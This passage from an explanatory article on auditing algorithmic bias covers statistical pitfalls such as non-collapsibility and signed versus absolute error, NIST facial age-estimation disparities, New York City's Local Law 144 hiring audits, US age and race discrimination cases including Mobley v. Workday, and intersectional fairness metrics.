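| Old | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 | +40 points | 9 |
| Everyone | 60 of 200 | 140 of 200 | +40 points | 5.4 |

The odds ratio is 9 at each age but 5.4 overall. This difference, called non-collapsibility, occurs because odds don't rise in proportion to rates, so the odds for a pooled rate aren't the average of the subgroups' odds. The gap in percentage points doesn't have this problem.

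Logistic regression, a standard way to analyze yes-or-no outcomes, gives results as odds ratios. Both groups have the same ages, yet adding age to the regression raises the odds ratio for group B from 5.4 to 9. An auditor can easily misread this increase as a sign that age differences had been hiding part of the disparity.

Non-collapsibility changes the size of an odds ratio but, unlike Simpson's paradox, can't reverse its direction.

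Unlike the odds ratio, the directional ratio from counterfactual pairs doesn't change when subgroups with the same ratio are pooled. Suppose an auditor tests an A version and a B version of each patient, and the model's two answers vary independently. At both ages, the model flags only the B version in 45% of pairs and only the A version in 5%, a ratio of 9. The pooled ratio is also 9, because it is a weighted average of the subgroup ratios. One auditor could therefore report a directional ratio of 9 and another a pooled odds ratio of 5.4 for the same model.

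The area under the curve (AUC), a common performance measure for clinical models, is also non-collapsible. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Suppose a model gives patients in one group a score of 5 if they have the outcome and 4 if they don't, and gives patients in a second group 9 and 8. The AUC is a perfect 1 within each group. If the groups are the same size and half the patients in each have the outcome, the pooled AUC is 0.75, because patients with the outcome in the first group score lower than patients without it in the second.

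For the AUC, this can reverse a comparison between two models. A rival model with an AUC of 0.8 in both groups and overall would have the lower AUC in each group but the higher pooled AUC. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) prove that an auditor can check every pair of groups and still miss such a reversal, because it sometimes appears only when three or more groups are mixed. They build on earlier studies of the AUC's non-collapsibility, including a 2026 paper on clinical AI by Matos, Van Calster and colleagues.

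Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods of estimating how uncertain a language model's answers are, looking for cases where combining tasks reverses which method looks better. In 238 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method was better both overall and on each of four tasks. In 62 of those pairs, some mix of the tasks would have made the other method look better overall. Only 13 of the 62 reversals also appeared in a second dataset under all three definitions of a correct answer. These reversals disappeared when the researchers converted scores to ranks within each task. A hospital could also convert scores to ranks within each demographic group, but if one group is actually at higher risk, the ranks would no longer show it.

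## Facial age estimation: errors that can make one group look older and another younger

Software that estimates a person's age from a photograph can guess too high or too low. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, companies might use such software to control access to alcohol sales or adult websites. It could then let a minor through if its estimate is too high, or refuse an adult if its estimate is too low.

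Because estimates are often wrong by several years, companies usually add a buffer. Under a "Challenge 25" policy with a legal limit of 18, the system passes anyone whose estimated age is 25 or more, and everyone else has to prove their age in another way, such as by showing an ID card. An adult who is estimated to be under 25 and has no ID card may be shut out.

A higher age threshold stops more minors but also delays more adults. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) measure this trade-off in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a NIST report that covers 33 algorithms and was last updated in August 2025. With a threshold of 25, the newest algorithm from the British company Yoti wrongly passed 6.7% of 17-year-olds and refused 9.2% of adults. With a threshold of 28, it passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds and refused 15.2% of adults.

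### Signed and absolute error

The signed error is the estimated age minus the true age, so +3 means the estimate is three years too high. Developers usually report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign.

Suppose a system without a buffer passes everyone it estimates to be 18 or older. It overestimates the age of everyone in group A by three years and underestimates the age of everyone in group B by three years.

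| True age | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Estimate 19, wrongly passed | Estimate 13, correctly refused |
| 20 | Estimate 23, correctly passed | Estimate 17, wrongly refused |

Suppose a minimum-age check overestimates everyone's age by three years in group A and underestimates it by three years in group B. The mean absolute error is three years in both groups, but all the people wrongly let through are in A and all those wrongly refused are in B. If the groups are the same size, the mean signed error across everyone is zero. An auditor needs the signed error for each group to see the problem.

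The mean absolute error can hide opposite disparities between boys and girls. In the NIST report, Yoti's oldest algorithm and one from the Irish company Daon both had a mean absolute error of 4.1 years for people aged 18 to 24. Under Challenge 25, Yoti's algorithm wrongly passed 1.2% of boys and 9.0% of girls aged 14 to 17, while Daon's wrongly passed 9.4% of boys and 6.7% of girls.

### Which 17-year-olds get through

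Hanaoka and colleagues group portraits from US immigration offices by combinations of sex, region of birth and single year of age. Few of the audits in the earlier sections come close to this level of detail. The 12 combinations of sex and region each contain between 316 images (West African boys) and 1,563 (East Asian boys) at age 17, and between 420 and 2,269 at age 18.

The table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom three algorithms wrongly passed under Challenge 25. The first comes from the Chinese company Hangzhuo AIlu.

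| Region of birth | AIlu: girls / boys | Daon: girls / boys | Yoti (newest): girls / boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 39% / 55% | 21% / 23% | 11% / 1.2% |
| West Africa | 61% / 67% | 25% / 13% | 14% / 4% |
| Eastern Europe | 66% / 44% | 3% / 3% | 5% / 0.6% |
| East Asia | 40% / 34% | 10% / 17% | 12% / 2% |
| South-East Asia | 48% / 53% | 13% / 16% | 14% / 3% |
| South Asia | 51% / 68% | 9% / 19% | 12% / 1.6% |

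Yoti's algorithm passed more girls than boys in every region, though the size of the gap varied. This pattern is common among the 33 algorithms, 26 of which have a published rate for girls at least as high as the rate for boys in all six regions.

For AIlu's algorithm, the rate for girls is 22 points higher than the rate for boys among Eastern Europeans but 17 points lower among South Asians. Over all regions and ages 14 to 17, the rates look close, at 36.1% for girls and 34.1% for boys. If the six regions count equally, the rates at age 17 are about 51% for girls and 54% for boys, so even the direction of the overall gap depends on the mix of people.

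The Gail–Simon test from the triage section confirms this reversal. With six regions, the smaller total has to exceed 7.48, and AIlu's is about 54, based on the published rates and margins of error. Daon's algorithm and two from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology also exceed the threshold, with totals of roughly 10 to 14. After correcting for the 33 algorithms tested, only AIlu's result is clearly significant. But the reversal in Daon's algorithm is probably real too, because it also passed more West African girls than boys at age 16 (16% against 7%).

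AIlu's algorithm nevertheless gets the best score on the report's summary measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is the average difference in rates between pairs of groups, divided by twice the average rate. At age 17, it is 0.13 for AIlu's algorithm and 0.59 for one from Regula Forensics, a US-based company. Yet AIlu's algorithm wrongly passes 34% to 68% of 17-year-olds, depending on the group, while Regula's wrongly passes 0% to 9%. Dividing by the average makes AIlu's inequality look small because its error rate is high in every group.

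### One algorithm, errors in both directions

The report also gives signed errors in years. The next table shows them for Neurotechnology's older algorithm, along with the share of 17-year-olds wrongly passed under Challenge 25.

| Sex and region of birth | Signed error at 17 | Signed error at 26 | 17-year-olds wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, West Africa | +9.8 | +4.4 | 84% |
| Male, East Africa | +9.2 | +4.7 | 76% |
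| Male, East Asia | +5.9 | −0.4 | 36% |
| Female, East Asia | +4.5 | −2.6 | 24% |
| Female, Eastern Europe | +3.2 | −0.8 | 12% |
| Female, South Asia | +3.0 | −2.4 | 13% |

At 17, the algorithm overestimates the age of every group, including the six not shown, so the groups differ only in the size of the error. At 26, it overestimates some groups and underestimates others. The average estimate is almost 31 for East African men and just over 23 for East Asian women, so a Challenge 25 system would refuse far more of the women. Because the positive and negative errors offset each other, the average signed error over all 12 groups is only +0.3 years.

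The comparison between East Asian and Eastern European women reverses with age:

| True age | East Asian women | Eastern European women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | +4.5 | +3.2 | +1.3 |
| 21 | +1.1 | +1.1 | 0 |
| 26 | −2.6 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

Based on the published margins of error, the difference is more than five standard errors from zero at age 17 and about 16 standard errors from zero at age 26, so chance can't explain the reversal. If an auditor grouped ages 17 to 26 into one band and weighted each year equally, the difference would be only −0.2 years. An algorithm from Nominder, another Lithuanian company, shows the same reversal on a smaller scale, from +0.7 years at age 17 to −0.3 at age 26.

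Here, both kinds of mistake are more common in the same group, unlike in the example of groups A and B. Compared with Eastern Europeans, East Asian girls are wrongly passed more often, and the lower estimates for East Asian women in their mid-twenties should lead to more wrongful refusals. The algorithm's estimates rise too slowly with age for everyone, but especially for East Asian women.

These patterns are specific to particular algorithms, and an audit of one version can be badly out of date for the next. Neurotechnology's next version cut the rate of wrongful passes from 84% to 10% among West African boys and from 76% to 12% among East African boys. The rate for East Asian boys stayed about the same, at 37%, which was now the highest of any group.

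Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that new algorithms from Yoti and the Swiss firm Privately joined NIST's evaluation in January 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that differences between demographic groups were shrinking among the newest algorithms in the May update. The lowest Challenge 25 rate of wrongful passes was 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 points, for an algorithm from the German company Dermalog. Dermalog's previous entry had passed 15.2% of 17-year-olds in the August 2025 report. That would be a large improvement if the two figures measure the same thing.

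### What region of birth leaves out

These tables use region of birth as a proxy for race, so none of them directly breaks results down by race and age. Hanaoka and colleagues grouped 34 countries into the six regions and excluded countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, such as the United States, Britain and France. The tables therefore can't show how the software performs on Black and white Americans. They also don't separate ethnic groups within a country such as Nigeria, where the largest group makes up about 30% of the population.

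NIST's police photographs have race labels, but Hanaoka and colleagues consider them too unreliable to use. They also chose not to estimate skin tone from the images. Lighting and camera settings change how skin looks in a photograph, and an algorithm may respond to many other features, such as cheekbones, eyebrows or jaw shape.

The published margins of error are also too narrow in places. For Eastern European boys aged 17, several algorithms have a wrongful pass rate of "0.000 ± 0.000". These margins come from bootstrapping, which fails when nobody in a group has the outcome, as it did for the two girls in the census data. Every group has at least 316 images, so an exact 95% interval would run from zero to at most about 1.2%, which is still low.

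### The Australian trial

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) covers age estimation in an official trial of age checks funded by Australia. It includes 13 vendors and about 28,000 tests on facial images. The best systems had a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years.

Some systems were less accurate for older adults, for non-Caucasian users and for female-presenting people close to an age limit. The trial's summary lists these groups separately and gives no signed errors for them, so it doesn't show whether the software overestimated or underestimated their ages, or whether ethnicity mattered more at some ages than at others. The summary also says that Indigenous people are underrepresented in the vendors' training data.

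The final report found no significant disparity in error rates by skin tone, but a Guardian analysis of the data challenged this. According to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*, the analysis found that the software was less accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds. Young people from these groups were more likely to pass as over the age limit, and older people were more likely to fail.

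Both findings could be right, because people with similar skin tones can belong to different ethnic groups. The Guardian's result might be due to more scattered estimates for these groups, which would cause more errors on both sides of an age limit. Or the software might overestimate younger people's ages and underestimate older people's, as Neurotechnology's algorithm did with East Asian women. Average signed errors by ethnicity and age would distinguish the two explanations, because scatter alone doesn't change the average.

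### From Gender Shades to image conditions

*Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) is the best-known crossed audit of face software. It tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, and compared groups defined by both skin tone and gender. The programs made by far the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, a disparity that separate comparisons by skin tone and gender would have understated. The errors differed in size between groups, but the disparity did not reverse direction.

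In *CIFA* (2026), Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues add photo conditions to this kind of audit. They also tested gender classification, not age estimation, using two models and three public face data sets. They grouped faces by combinations of race, age, lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses. The largest gap was in the UTKFace data set, where one model classified 92.3% of all faces correctly but only 65.9% in its worst group.

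Image conditions also affect age estimation. Hanaoka and colleagues also tested webcam photographs from US border crossings. Under a Challenge 28 policy for a legal limit of 21, an algorithm from the Portuguese company Youverse wrongly passed 3.0% of males and 3.1% of females aged 14 to 20 in the immigration portraits. In the border photographs, it passed 18.1% of males and 8.3% of females, a gap that an audit based only on good-quality portraits would have missed.

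But each added condition makes the cells smaller. Aslam and colleagues split both lighting and image quality into three levels for two of their data sets, which gives nine times as many cells before they add accessories. Splitting NIST's sample of 316 West African boys nine ways would leave about 35 per cell. At the 4% rate of Yoti's newest algorithm, one or two boys in each cell would wrongly pass.

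Aslam and colleagues leave out very small groups but don't give the minimum group size or the number of people in the worst group. For a model to be right 65.91% of the time, a group must have at least 44 images, with 29 of them correct. With 44 images, the 95% interval for accuracy would run from about 50% to 80%.

The worst of many small cells also tends to look worse than it is (see the section on clinical models). If the model were equally accurate everywhere, the worst of 100 cells with 44 images each would still be about 10 points below average. The actual gap was 26 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

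Small groups make it just as hard to tell whether a fix works. Aslam and colleagues tried six ways of improving accuracy for the worst groups, and none worked consistently across models and data sets. One method, which trains the model to do better on whichever group has the highest error, raised the worst group's accuracy in UTKFace from 65.9% to 72.7%, or three more correct images in a group of 44. The method also lowered overall accuracy from 92.3% to 89.4%. Aslam and colleagues used a single random seed, so they can't show how much of the improvement would have come from retraining alone.

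## Which groups the law compares: New York City's audit rule and US age cases

An auditor can't test every possible group. Local Law 144 sets the minimum that auditors must test for hiring software used in New York City. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer can't use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

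### What auditors must calculate

The *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York requires auditors of tools that select people to calculate a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and each of the 14 combinations of the two. It does not require them for age. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, cites research that links the omission of age, disability and pregnancy to industry lobbying.

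If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a large disparity if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with a median of 50, but the standard deviation is 15 points in the first group and 10 in the second. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score above 65, it will interview 16% of the first group and 7% of the second, a ratio of 0.42.

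*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, states that the law requires an audit but does not require employers to take any specific action based on the results, though other discrimination laws still apply.

The city's rules include an example with 2,571 invented applicants. The table shows how many the tool selected.

| | Men | Women |
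|---|---|---|
| White | 215 of 412 (52.2%) | 197 of 385 (51.2%) |
| Asian | 167 of 321 (52.0%) | 135 of 295 (45.8%) |
| Two or more races | 52 of 115 (45.2%) | 44 of 98 (44.9%) |
| Hispanic | 90 of 205 (43.9%) | 82 of 190 (43.2%) |
| Black | 95 of 226 (42.0%) | 75 of 164 (45.7%) |
| Pacific Islander | 37 of 87 (42.5%) | 15 of 32 (46.9%) |
| Native American | 11 of 24 (45.8%) | 7 of 17 (41.2%) |
| Everyone | 667 of 1,390 (48.0%) | 555 of 1,181 (47.0%) |

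Men lead women by one point overall, but Black women lead Black men by 3.7 points. That apparent reversal is 0.7 standard errors from zero, so it could easily be due to chance. The rules don't require auditors to report a confidence interval or a significance test.

The official example also contains an error. Its separate table for race gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50% and an impact ratio of 0.97. The 50% is impossible because a group's rate must lie between the rates for its men and its women, which are 43.9% and 43.2% here. Adding the figures for Hispanic men and women gives 172 selected out of 395, a rate of 43.5% and an impact ratio of 0.84.

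### The 2% exclusion

Native American women are the only crossed group in the example with an impact ratio below four-fifths, at 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let the auditor omit the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, including this one. The published summary must still give the category's size, its selection rate and the auditor's reason for the exclusion.

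A small group's figures are unreliable because it contains few people, but the 2% rule looks at its share of the data.

| People in the audit | Largest category the auditor may leave out | 95% margin for that category at a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 168 | 3 | Too few to calculate |
| 2,571 | 51 | ±14 points |
| 40,000 | 799 | ±3.5 points |
| 500,000 | 9,999 | ±1 point |

The first row has the same sample size as the city's second example, in which the four Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the data. The auditor must therefore report their impact ratio, which is 1.00 because three of the four scored above the median.

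In a large audit, the rule can exclude groups large enough to measure well. Suppose 40,000 people apply and the highest selection rate of any group is 50%. One racial category has 1,200 applicants, or 3% of the total. The tool selects 300 of the 600 men in that category (50%) and 180 of the 600 women (30%).

The category as a whole has a rate of 40% and a ratio of exactly 0.80, so it passes the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio is 0.60, and their rate is about ten standard errors below 50%. But 600 people are only 1.5% of the data, so the auditor may leave out the ratios for both the women and the men. A reader could still calculate the women's ratio by dividing their 30% rate by 50%, if the auditor followed the rule and published the rate.

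Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors often omitted impact ratios for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders and for Native Americans. Setting a minimum group size and reporting an uncertainty interval for every group above it would remove the unreliable ratios and keep the reliable ones.

### Pooling jobs and employers

City guidance allows an auditor to combine data from every employer that uses a tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. The rules let auditors use test data when there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, but the department has not defined that term.

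Gerchick and colleagues object that an employer can publish an audit containing little or none of its own data. Employers set different cut-offs for the same tool, so a figure pooled across employers may not describe any of them. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from HireVue, which sells interview and assessment software, appeared to share some results.

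Pooling can hide disparities in individual jobs, as it did in the pymetrics data. It also raises the number of people an auditor may leave out under the 2% rule. If 600 of an employer's 10,000 applicants belong to a group, that group makes up 6% of the employer's data. In a pool of 100,000 applicants with no other members of the group, it makes up only 0.6%, so the auditor may leave it out.

### What the published audits show

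Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organizations. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing men with women.

Chance could produce much of this pattern. If a tool gives everyone a 50% chance of selection and each of the 14 crossed groups has 100 people, the lowest observed selection rate will typically be about 41% and the highest about 59%, a ratio of 0.7. At least one ratio will fall below 0.8 more than 90% of the time. Comparing the same people only by sex, 700 men against 700 women, would typically give a ratio of about 0.96. The 53% therefore doesn't estimate the share of tools that discriminate.

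Missing data adds further uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated each group's selection rate as if every unknown applicant belonged to it, first assuming that the tool had rejected them all and then that it had selected them all. The city's example has 250 unknown applicants in addition to the 2,571. With this method, the selection rate for Black women would range from 75 of 414 (18%) to 325 of 414 (79%).

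With these bounds, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption behind the bounds is unrealistic. The figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants have the same demographic mix as the known ones.

Some audits used invented data. One used applicant scores from a random-number function, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Neither would show much about how the tool treats real people.

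Compliance also appears to be low. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and 2024 follow-ups for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

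In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### A fair overall result is not a defense

US courts have their own rules about which groups to compare. Many of the cases concern disparate impact, a claim that an employer's practice harms a protected group, even unintentionally. The main federal laws are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex among other attributes, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects workers aged 40 and over.

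In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test to decide who could be considered for promotion. It then promoted a higher share of the Black candidates who passed than of the white candidates who passed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

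The agency argued that the final result favored Black candidates. The Supreme Court rejected this defense 5–4 because Title VII protects individuals, and the promotions did not help the Black candidates whom the test had eliminated. An employer therefore can't defend a biased screening tool by pointing to a balanced set of hires.

### Choosing the age bands

In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether the reasoning in *Teal*, which concerned stages of a process, also applies to subgroups. The company had laid off about 100 people, and workers over 50 claimed that the layoffs had affected them disproportionately. Workers aged 40 and over had fared no worse as a whole than younger ones, because those in their forties had fared well. The court allowed the claim, although appeals courts in the Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits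 had rejected claims of this kind.

An invented example shows how much depends on the bands. A company uses software to decide which of its 800 workers to keep.

| Age | Kept |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| 40–49 | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| 50–59 | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| 60 and over | 30 of 100 (30%) |

| Comparison | Rates | Older rate / younger rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and over with under 40 | 50% and 50% | 1.00 |
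| 50 and over with under 50 | 35% and 55% | 0.64 |
| 50 and over with under 40 | 35% and 50% | 0.70 |
| 60 and over with under 60 | 30% and 53% | 0.57 |

The first comparison shows no disparity, and the other three fail the four-fifths rule. Under the approach in the Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits, a 55-year-old would have no disparate-impact claim, because the group the ADEA protects did as well as everyone else.

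The objection to *Karlo* is that workers can choose the age band after seeing the data. The Second Circuit had warned in 1989 that an 85-year-old could claim discrimination against people aged 85 and over even if everyone hired was in their late seventies. Testing several bands also makes false positives more likely. Suppose a company treats all ages alike, and the shares of its workers aged at least 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 are 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A worker who tests all five cut-offs will find at least one significant difference about 16% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

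A correction for multiple tests deals with this problem without banning subgroup comparisons. With five cut-offs, the Bonferroni method requires a difference of 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.96. The difference at age 50 in the example is 4.9 standard errors, well above that threshold.

The trial judge in *Karlo* had excluded the workers' statistics partly because their expert made no such correction. The Third Circuit found the judge's standard too strict and sent the question back. It seems right to allow the subgroup claim but demand strong evidence for it, because barring the claim would let an employer offset harm to workers in their fifties by favoring workers in their forties.

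### Race and age under separate laws

A claim that combines race with sex can rest on Title VII alone, but a claim that combines race with age involves two laws. The next example shows how a disparity could go undetected under each law.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| 40 and over | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The tool selects 40% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.80. It also selects 40% of applicants aged 40 and over and 50% of younger applicants, also a ratio of 0.80. Neither ratio is below four-fifths, but the tool selects older Black applicants at only 0.60 times the rate of either older white applicants or younger Black applicants.

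In *Frappied v. Affinity Blackjack* (2020), women over 40 had lost their jobs after a new owner took over a Colorado casino. The Tenth Circuit allowed them to sue for "sex-plus-age" discrimination under Title VII, although that law doesn't cover age. They needed to show that they had fared worse than men over 40, not that women in general had fared worse than men.

By the same reasoning, an older Black applicant could compare the 30% with the 50% for older white applicants and sue under Title VII. But *Frappied* was not about race, and it binds only the federal courts of the Tenth Circuit. The comparison with younger Black applicants would be an age claim under the ADEA, where employers need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. That is an easier defense than under Title VII, which requires a practice with a disparate impact to be job-related and necessary for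 the business.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most prominent US lawsuit over AI hiring software includes claims about both race and age, but treats them separately. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to process applications, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* of May 2025 concerned only the age claim, which it allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join. More than 15,000 have done so.

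In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Appeals courts in the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that only existing employees can, HR Dive (2026) reports. In June, Lin let claims against Workday under California law go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs allege bias against Black applicants, women and people over 40 as separate groups. Workday denies the claims and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

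On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse class status for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include ages. If so, nobody can use that data to test for an age disparity, let alone one that differs by race.

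Workday has tested its own products for bias, but the judge ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects the results, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She will hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027, and has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

Private lawsuits like this one matter more now that the federal government is retreating from disparate impact. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes the law as divided after President Trump's executive order of April 2025, which told federal agencies to stop using the theory as far as possible. The EEOC then moved to close workers' complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. An executive order can't repeal Title VII or the ADEA, so workers can still sue.

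### Is crossing the groups enough?

Kanubala and Valera doubt that comparing crossed groups detects what legal scholars mean by intersectional discrimination. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, they distinguish multiple discrimination, in which separate penalties for race and gender add up, from intersectional discrimination, which arises only from the combination of the two.

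Kanubala and Valera generated artificial data on 10,000 loan applicants for each of several kinds of bias and applied four common fairness measures. The scores were higher for multiple discrimination than for intersectional discrimination. They conclude that the measures respond more strongly to additive bias and can't identify where a disparity comes from.

Three simple patterns show that the second conclusion is right. In the table below, all four groups are the same size. The interaction is the Black women's rate, minus the rates for white women and Black men, plus the white men's rate. The last column uses the size-weighted measure from Kearns and colleagues (see the first section).

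| Pattern | White men / white women / Black men / Black women | Gap by sex and by race | Interaction | Lowest rate / highest | Size-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate penalties | 50% / 40% / 40% / 30% | 10 points each | 0 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| One group penalized | 50% / 50% / 50% / 30% | 10 points each | −20 points | 0.60 | 3.75 |
| Full reversal | 30% / 50% / 50% / 30% | 0 | −40 points | 0.60 | 2.5 |

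The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is the same for all three, so it can't be used to distinguish them. But the first conclusion doesn't hold in general. The size-weighted score is higher when the tool penalizes only Black women than when it applies two separate penalties. Which kind of bias scores higher depends on how strong the researcher makes each one.

The paper's definition also doesn't match its data. Kanubala and Valera define intersectional discrimination as an interaction with no overall gap by gender or by race. With four groups of equal size, this requires white men to have the same rate as Black women, and white women the same rate as Black men. Black women could then face intersectional discrimination only if white men were equally disadvantaged, as in the table's third row.

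In the artificial data for this category, the outcome instead differs only for Black women, as in the second row. That leaves gaps by both gender and race, and the definition rules out such gaps. The second row is also closer to the usual legal example, in which an employer treats Black women worse than everyone else.

Auditors can calculate an interaction from the four groups' rates, but the result depends on whether they compare the rates in percentage points or as ratios. Suppose the rates are 50% for white men, 40% for white women, 40% for Black men and 32% for Black women. In percentage points, subtracting 10 for race and 10 for sex predicts a rate of 30% for Black women, so their actual rate is 2 points higher than predicted. In ratios, there is no interaction, because each penalty multiplies the rate by 0.8, and 50% × 0.8 × 0.8 is 32%.

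A court may not need this calculation. The women in *Frappied* had to show only that they did worse than men of the same age, and separate penalties for age and sex could produce that gap as easily as an interaction between the two. European Union law has been less open to such claims. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the plaintiff in *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin*, a case about a pension rule that affected older gay employees. It held that two grounds can't combine into discrimination if neither can be established alone. Kanubala and Valera nonetheless cite the case as a clear example of intersectional discrimination.

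### Which groups count when there are thousands?

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities make 2,592 groups. Adding three age bands would raise that to 7,776.

They argue that a fairness standard should not be looser for smaller groups. The measure from Kearns and colleagues is looser for them because it multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. If the limit is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about every member and right about everyone else.

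Such a measure can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is right 15% of the time for one group and 85% of the time overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its score is 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 2%, the score doubles to 0.014, although the model treats the group no worse. New York's 2% rule has the same two flaws, because a group's share determines whether the auditor must report its ratio.

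The weighting is meant to stop an auditor from condemning a model on the basis of a few people. Himmelreich and colleagues reply that statistical precision depends on the number of people in a group, not on its share of the total. They propose setting a minimum level of performance for every group and testing it in one of two ways. An "optimist" assumes the model is fair and looks for a group clearly below the minimum, while a "pessimist" assumes the model is unfair until every group is clearly above the minimum.

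In New York's official example, the choice changes the result for 11 of the 14 groups. If the minimum selection rate is 41.8%, four-fifths of the rate for white men, the optimist passes all 14 groups by adding 1.64 standard errors to each group's rate, while the pessimist subtracts the same amount and passes only white men, white women and Asian men. The range for Native American women is 22% to 61%, so the data can't show whether they meet the minimum.

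The researchers acknowledge that an optimist can pass a model by collecting too little data to find a problem. The pessimist's result can depend on a tiny group. In the researchers' analysis of the COMPAS recidivism data, the lowest bound was for six Native American men aged 25 to 45. The models were right about them 94% of the time, but the bound was 79%.

A fixed minimum also works better for accuracy than for selection rates. A diagnostic model can be accurate enough for everyone, but the share of applicants an employer can select depends on how many jobs it has. In hiring, the minimum has to be relative to other groups' rates, as in the four-fifths rule.

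An auditor who treats all groups equally still has to decide which of the 2,592 to test. With 50,000 applicants, the average group would have 19 people. A Bonferroni correction for all 2,592 tests would require a difference of about 4.3 standard errors. For a group of 100 with a usual selection rate of 50%, that is a gap of 21 percentage points, compared with 10 for a single planned test. Each group an auditor adds therefore makes it harder to prove discrimination against the others.

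An auditor can limit this problem by choosing a short list of groups before seeing the results, based on past complaints, known discrimination in the industry or earlier audits of similar tools. For a hiring tool, that list should include combinations of race and age, which Local Law 144 omits. The auditor can still publish counts and intervals for the remaining groups, so that a later audit can use new data to test any that look badly treated.
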